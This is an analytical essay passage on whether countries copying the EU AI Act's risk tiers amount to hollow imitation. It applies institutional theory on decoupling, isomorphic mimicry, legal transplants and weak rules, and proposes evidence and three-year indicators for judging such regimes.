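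As with the public registers of government AI, a high score cannot show who borrowed from whom. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026), which uses similar tools to compare the AI Act with theories of ethics, makes no claim about which way ideas travelled. Das and Guha add that documents can look alike because drafters have a limited set of categories for describing AI systems.

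Searching for reused passages is a better method. The ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties group, compared US state bills with model bills, including one named after the software company Workday, to find copied language. It notes that legislators often make small but sometimes significant changes to what they copy. Searching translations of the Brazilian, Peruvian and Thai texts for the wording of Annex III would give much firmer evidence of borrowing than a single percentage. A researcher would still have to read the changes, since swapping "must" for "may" can turn a requirement into an option.

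Neither method measures enforcement or outcomes. To compare outcomes, researchers could send pairs of CVs, identical except for a career break, to employers that use ranking tools in Madrid, Jakarta and Lima. If the break lowered applicants' shortlisting rate by 12 percentage points in all three cities before the rules and by 3 points afterwards, that would be good evidence that protection had improved in all three. Researchers can't take the second measurement in Madrid until the EU's duties apply.

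### What a shared vocabulary is worth

Common labels have some value even when the duties behind them differ. A firm that sells in several countries can describe its tool's purpose, data, tests and human oversight once and reuse most of that file. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) builds a shared classification of the ISO standard, the NIST framework and the AI Act to support such reuse. This saves work, but the firm must still meet each set of rules separately.

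Regulators benefit when their countries share a list of high-risk uses as well as the names of the risk tiers. If the Spanish authority finds that a hiring tool discriminates and warns Peru, Peruvian officials know that recruitment is high-risk in their country too and which records to ask for. If Spain sent the same warning to Thailand, the tool would have no high-risk file there unless a decree had required one.

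Lawmakers may gain the most from published tiers, because a ministry that already had them could draft a law faster and companies would know the terms. In CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Bologa suggests that a single AI disaster could turn the Act into an "off-the-shelf" template for politicians elsewhere. But a law based on a guideline could inherit its gaps. If Saudi Arabia made its Principles binding as they stand, companies would still have no list of what counts as "high-risk".

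Shared terms can lead people to assume shared protections. If a supplier that used the ASEAN guide tells a hospital in Lima that its triage software has been "assessed as low-risk", the phrase means only that the supplier considers it low-risk. Journalists can make the same mistake on a larger scale, as Euronews did when it treated company citations of the Act as a sign that Brussels was beginning to set a global standard.

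Some disagreements will remain however carefully people translate between frameworks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out that a legal list and a risk measurement can rate the same system differently, as Saudi Arabia's tiers and scores can, and it keeps both ratings instead of merging them.

On balance, the shared vocabulary probably helps firms and regulators, who have lawyers to read the text behind the label. It is riskier for small buyers and for the people a system is used to assess, who usually see only the label. Wrongly labelling a tool "low-risk" is the more serious error, because the tool may escape scrutiny altogether, whereas a mistaken "high-risk" label brings extra paperwork. Much of the risk would disappear if companies cited the source beside the label, for example "high-risk, AI Act, Annex III point 4(a), self-assessed", so that a buyer in Lima could see whose definition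 it was and who had applied it.

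## Hollow imitation: the form of a rule without its function

A buyer in Lima who reads "high-risk, self-assessed" on a product learns something only if somebody did the assessment. The EU's tiers have mostly spread without the systems that support them, so some critics suspect hollow imitation, in which a government adopts an institution's visible form without the capacity or intent to make it work.

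### Signs, courthouses and commercial codes

Sociologists first described this pattern in companies and schools. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many departments and procedures that seem to have little influence on daily work. They thought organisations adopt formal structures partly because society regards them as proper, in addition to the standard explanation that such structures coordinate work efficiently. For example, a company puts up No Smoking signs partly to avoid accusations of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Such structures give an organisation legitimacy, and with it resources and better odds of survival, even if they do nothing for its work.

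An organisation's formal structure can then stop matching its actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. General rules fit individual cases badly, and close inspection would record every mismatch. Managers therefore inspect less, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often go along with this and accept credentials without checking them. Decoupling doesn't require dishonesty, and committed staff may still make things work informally. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse.

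They expected less decoupling where outsiders can judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has taught its graduates well. An AI risk label is also hard for outsiders to check. A rejected job applicant, for example, never sees the tool that ranked her.

In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell explain why organisations in the same field grow alike. They describe coercive pressure from bodies an organisation depends on, mimetic copying under uncertainty, and normative pressure from professionals who share the same training. The last two fit AI tiers fairly well, because ministries had to write AI policy with little experience, and lawyers and consultants in many capitals knew the EU's pyramid of risk tiers. But these processes explain only why a rule spreads, not whether it is enforced, since a ministry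 can copy a rule out of uncertainty and then enforce it well.

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) applied the idea to governments. It uses "isomorphic mimicry" to describe states that copy the outward forms of successful institutions and so hide the fact that their own don't work. A later book chapter by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, also titled *Looking like a state*, describes this as "looks like" taking the place of "does". In one of the 2012 cases, a foreign assistance mission spent millions of dollars building a modern courthouse and jail in the Solomon Islands. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

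Mozambique is a closer parallel to AI guidelines because it copied rules. On an international scorecard for public finance, it did better than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B on indicators for laws and formal systems but a C on those for implementation. Ministry officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

Pritchett and colleagues partly blame donors for rewarding governments that adopt "best practice" whether or not it works. This explanation doesn't apply easily to AI tiers. Nobody pays Saudi Arabia to publish guidelines, and it is much richer than the countries they studied. If the Saudi tiers are hollow, they are more likely aimed at investors and foreign partners than at donors, and the cause is more likely to be the government's priorities than a lack of money.

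*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), a statistical study of borrowed law, compared 49 countries. Ten, including England, France and Germany, had developed their legal orders largely at home, and 39 had received theirs from abroad. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard called a transplant "receptive" if the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or its population already knew the basic principles. They combined five ratings, including the efficiency of the courts and the absence of corruption, into an index of how well legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995.

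Countries that were receptive to transplanted law did about as well as the countries it came from. The 28 unreceptive ones scored roughly 0.7 standard deviations lower on institutional quality, controlling for legal family and OECD membership. The model implies that these weaker institutions reduced their income per head to a little over a third of what it would otherwise have been. The transplants were whole legal systems, mostly from the nineteenth century and often imposed by colonisers, so these results are a poor guide to what happens when a ministry borrows the EU's four risk labels.

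Their criterion for adaptation is more useful. A country can change little, as long as someone makes an informed choice among alternatives. Colombia adopted Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly. Its legislators dropped a requirement for state approval of new corporations, apparently without considering the effect on business, and restored it decades later, when most other countries had relaxed theirs. Japan's drafters compared foreign systems for years. They began with French law, ended with a mostly German civil code, and left room in it for local custom.

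### Other ways for a rule to be weak

A rule that changes nothing isn't necessarily an imitation. In *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, a book on Latin America, Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019) measure a rule's strength by how much the outcome differs from what it would have been without the rule.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 employers use CV-ranking tools and 20 of them would test for bias without being told to. If a strict rule requires all 100 to test and 35 do, compliance is low, but the rule has changed what 15 employers do. If a modest guideline instead asks only the 25 largest employers to test, including those 20, and all 25 do, compliance is perfect, but the guideline has changed what only five employers do. Brinks and colleagues would call the strict rule stronger, although a count of violations would favor the guideline.

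Brinks and colleagues call a rule "insignificant" when everyone obeys it but it changes nothing. Many Latin American states have laws that require consultation with indigenous communities before mining or drilling. Brinks and colleagues cite a study of 66 such procedures in Bolivia, Mexico and Peru, all of which ended in approval. The ASEAN guide runs a similar risk because companies choose their own ratings, so a company can follow it faithfully without changing anything.

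In plain non-enforcement, by contrast, the rule is demanding but officials don't apply it. Sometimes lawmakers never meant it seriously, and sometimes officials lack the means to enforce it. Others choose not to enforce it, as in Chile, Colombia and Peru, where local politicians with poor constituents often tolerate squatters and street vendors because eviction would cause hardship and lose them votes. None of this requires a foreign law to copy. A penalty can also be too small to matter even when officials always impose it. After a 2000 French law required parties to field equal numbers of men and women, the larger parties could afford to pay the fine instead of complying.

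Some rules have little effect at first but gain force later. Brinks and colleagues report research from Bolivia, where consultation laws brought indigenous communities significant benefits once the government had adopted rules to implement them. In their first years, it would have been accurate to call those laws symbolic.

Deliberate adaptation can also look like a poor copy. Beckert (2010) notes the argument that imitation never produces an identical copy, so an article missing from the copy proves neither bad faith nor careful thought. Brazil's National Justice Council turned the EU's self-declared exemptions into a published list that a committee can revise. That gave outsiders more control over classification, which is hard to explain if the change was made only for show.

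People can follow a rule without achieving its purpose. Scholars usually treat decoupling as a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* adds a second kind, a gap between practice and purpose. For example, a retailer could complete every fairness form honestly and on time while its hiring tool kept giving lower scores to women with career breaks. Inspectors who checked only the forms would find nothing wrong.

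### The charge, premise by premise

The case against the borrowed tiers is that governments adopt them without the means to enforce them and still gain a reputation for responsible regulation. They then have little reason, the argument goes, to add enforcement later, so the companies and agencies that use AI carry on as before.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Evidence that exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
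| The government adopted the tiers | Published texts | Plentiful |
| It left out the machinery | Legal powers, staff numbers, budgets | Good on powers, thin on staff and money |
| It gained reputation anyway | Investors, partners or rankings that reward the text alone | Mostly indirect |
| Conduct did not change | Audits, refusals and penalties, or behaviour before and after | Almost none |

The texts establish the first premise for Saudi Arabia, Peru and Brazil's courts. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have only drafts, so it is too early to charge them with hollow imitation.

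The texts also partly support the second premise. Saudi Arabia's Principles set no penalty, and Peru's secretariat has no fines of its own to impose. In February, *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* (Kuniawan, 2026) reported that experts broadly welcomed Indonesia's draft regulation but warned of an "execution gap", partly because nobody had settled who would enforce it. But enforcement also depends on staff and money, so a regulator may be weaker or stronger than its legal powers suggest. Colombia's AI policy has a budget, but the total doesn't show how much of it pays for checking AI systems.

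The third premise is the least documented. The Mozambican scorecard shows how the mechanism could work, since a high mark for laws raised the average regardless of what happened in the ministries. Governments could benefit in the same way from comparisons of AI policy that score only documents. SDAIA's "motivational badges" confer reputation directly, but their value depends on whether customers and investors care about them. A researcher could test the premise by showing investors two descriptions of the same country, one with a tiered guideline and one without, and comparing their ratings.

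The fourth premise needs the kind of evidence that exists for Indian schools. In 1996 researchers visited rural schools in several states and found 48% of teachers absent. India then launched a national programme that paid for buildings, hiring and training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers went back in 2008, school resources had improved, but their preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48%.

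Nobody has published a comparable before-and-after measurement for AI tiers. Albous and colleagues note that few studies of the Gulf examine how national strategies become practice. The Saudi evidence on enforcement is a law firm's statement from January 2024 that it knew of none, and we can infer little from it about the end of 2026. Audits and refusals may have happened in private, and company surveys such as the one by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO were not designed to isolate the effect of any country's guideline.

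Even if the first three premises held, the fourth wouldn't necessarily follow. A Saudi retailer might test its hiring tool to avoid fines under the data-protection law, or because a state-owned customer expects it to follow SDAIA. In Brazil's courts, judges tend to comply with the National Justice Council without asking how binding its instructions are. So a text with weak enforcement can still change conduct when a stronger institution gives people a reason to follow it. The charge of hollow imitation is a reasonable suspicion about Saudi Arabia and Peru, but nobody has proved it for either.

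### Guidelines that grew into bills

Defenders of soft rules reply that every regime has to start somewhere, and Malaysia is their best example. It published voluntary guidelines in September 2024, and 22 months later the government was consulting on a bill. According to *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* (2026), an article by the Indian cybersecurity organisation CyberPeace, the consultation paper warned that sectors were developing "differing standards and approaches" and that existing tools mostly respond after something has gone wrong. The proposed authority would also have an arm for training, templates and a testing sandbox. Several submissions asked for clearer thresholds and tougher enforcement.

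India saw no need for a separate AI law in its November 2025 guidelines, but in July 2026 the electronics ministry's top official signalled that the government was exploring one, according to CyberPeace. Deepfakes probably prompted this shift more than the guidelines did.

The Malaysian case supports the reply only partly. The bill has slipped to early 2027, and the three tiers came with the bill, so the case doesn't show a borrowed tier becoming law. Nor does it show how often guidelines lead to laws. In Colombia, members of Congress have filed several AI bills that lapsed. A guideline can even delay a law, because a minister questioned about AI can point to the guideline. Meyer and Rowan would expect this, since they argue that the right structure protects an organisation from having its conduct questioned.

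The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly treats ASEAN's voluntary approach as a possible stopgap that gives members time to build capacity. It says a regional review mechanism, national AI offices, technical support and funding would have to follow, and warns that without them the approach "could slip into insignificance". The reply can therefore be tested, because a first stage should leave visible preparations for a second.

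### Leaving the machinery out on purpose

A government with few inspectors might be wise not to copy the EU's procedures. Pritchett and colleagues themselves warn of "premature load bearing", in which a young organisation fails because outsiders ask it to do overly complex tasks too soon. A small ministry would face this problem if it had to supervise technical files, run a database and investigate hiring tools from its first day. Indonesian defenders of their country's light draft make roughly this argument.

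Pritchett and colleagues also distinguish between solutions that transfer easily between countries, such as vaccines, and services that depend on thousands of individual judgments, such as teaching. A list of banned uses is a bit like a vaccine, since any country can adopt it with little effort. Checking whether a particular tool falls under the list takes judgment each time, and local staff have to learn to do it.

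The reply is strongest where the government replaced what it left out. Thailand's draft relies on strict liability, so injured people and their lawyers would do some of the enforcement that inspectors do elsewhere. India's committee recommended an incident database and explained why it preferred evidence of harm to a fixed list. Both look like the informed choice that Berkowitz and colleagues describe. Saudi Arabia's voluntary registration is a much weaker substitute for the EU's compulsory registration.

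Scarce capacity explains why a ministry would drop conformity assessment, but not why it would keep the term, as Saudi Arabia did. Companies and their customers may reasonably take the term to mean that a procedure exists. A guideline stating that no one checks the rating would take just as few resources and be much harder to call hollow.

### A benchmark that has not started

Calling these frameworks hollow imitations means comparing them with an EU law whose high-risk duties have not started. For now, neither a Saudi retailer nor a Spanish one has to meet those duties, although the Spanish one is probably preparing to.

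This is a good answer to anyone who treats the EU as proof that the full system works. It is weaker for the bans, most of which have carried penalties since August 2025 and so offer some basis for comparison. The EU has also written fines and starting dates into law, so companies and courts can hold it to them. Meyer and Rowan point out that an organisation that promises reform makes its present arrangements look illegitimate. The EU accepted that consequence when it announced a delay, whereas a government whose guideline sets no dates never has to.

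Brinks and colleagues would classify repeated delays as instability, another form of weakness, in which lawmakers change rules until the rules suit the people they were supposed to constrain. One postponement that leaves the requirements largely intact doesn't amount to that. A second one in 2027 would be much harder to explain, and the EU's own high-risk tier would then deserve the suspicion its imitators now face.

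### A badge and no known refusals

In a hypothetical scheme close to Saudi Arabia's, an agency publishes four risk tiers. Companies rate their own systems, register if they want to, and receive a badge for good conduct. Three years later, nobody outside the agency has heard of it rejecting a rating.

The missing refusals look damning, but their meaning depends on how many ratings the agency reviewed. Assume that a reviewer catches half of all wrong labels. The chance that an honest agency would have corrected nobody is then:

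| Ratings reviewed | Share that are wrong | Chance of no corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 78% |
| 200 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 1% | 37% |

An empty record means almost nothing after ten reviews, but after 200 reviews with an error rate of 5%, it would be strong evidence that nobody is really looking. Companies that volunteer for review are probably more careful than the rest, though, and if their error rate is 1%, an empty record after 200 reviews is unremarkable. It is also not evidence about the companies that never registered.

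An agency may also correct labels without refusing anything. If its staff phone a retailer to explain that a CV-ranking tool belongs in the high tier, and the retailer changes the label, the scheme has worked without a refusal. Counting only refusals would miss these informal corrections, which are the most sensible way to run a new regime.

The four premises give a mixed result for this scheme. The tiers exist, the agency has no power to compel anyone, and the badge is designed as a reputational reward, but whether conduct has changed is unknown. As long as the agency is open about the scheme being voluntary, it has nothing to hide, so "insignificant" is probably a better description than "camouflage". But if a company can earn the badge with a checklist that nobody verifies, buyers may be misled into thinking the agency examined the system. If the agency instead tests a sample of tools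 before awarding the badge, the scheme serves a real purpose even without penalties.

So an outside observer can't conclude from the missing refusals that the scheme is hollow. But if after three years the agency still hasn't published how many ratings it reviewed and changed, that counts somewhat against the scheme, since an agency with good figures would normally publish them. Confidentiality might justify withholding names, but hardly totals.

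### What to look for in three years

A new regulator is unlikely to match an old one in three years. Pritchett and colleagues divided each country's progress in state capability by its years of independence to estimate its annual pace. At that pace, the 15 weakest countries would need an average of 672 years to reach Singapore's level. This straight-line method is crude, but the result is a reason to look for early signs of function instead of a finished inspectorate.

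| By the end of | A young regime | A hollow regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | Names the unit that checks ratings, with its staff and budget | Names a committee and its principles |
| Year 2 | Publishes how many ratings it reviewed and how many changed | Publishes how many companies registered or won badges |
| Year 2 | Answers complaints from people affected | Has no route for complaints, or reports none received |
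| Year 3 | Has moved a large company or a state body to a higher tier | Has corrected nobody, or only a small firm |
| Year 3 | Has revised a rule because of a local case | Has revised its text only to match new foreign models |

No single row is decisive. A small country might have few dangerous systems, and a regulator's first hundred companies might happen to comply. But if a regime fails all five rows after three years, there is no good explanation left, unless a law with real powers is already in force or close to a vote.

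Agencies could learn to imitate these signs too. Meyer and Rowan warn that inspection can become a ceremony, and an agency would lose nothing by refusing one obscure start-up and publicising the refusal widely. An outside body such as the national audit office can make imitation harder by drawing 30 registered systems at random and rating them again from the published criteria. If it disagreed with six of the 30 labels, the true error rate would probably lie between 8% and 39%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to rule out the claim that self-assessment almost never goes wrong.

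Changes in conduct also need a comparison. Suppose the share of employers that test hiring tools for bias rises from 20% to 35% in the three years after a guideline appears, while in a similar country without one it rises from 20% to 30%. The guideline then accounts for about five percentage points, and the rest probably comes from customers, vendors or the general mood. A ministry that credited the guideline with the whole rise would overstate its effect threefold.

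The three years should run from publication for a guideline and from the date the duties apply for a law. A new document shouldn't restart the three years, or a ministry could put off the questions indefinitely by issuing new frameworks. The Saudi tiers therefore reached three years in September 2026, two months after SDAIA launched its new risk framework, so it is fair to ask SDAIA for its figures now. ASEAN's guide reaches three years in February 2027 and the rules for Brazil's courts in July 2028. The same questions should be asked about the EU's high-risk tier in December 2030.
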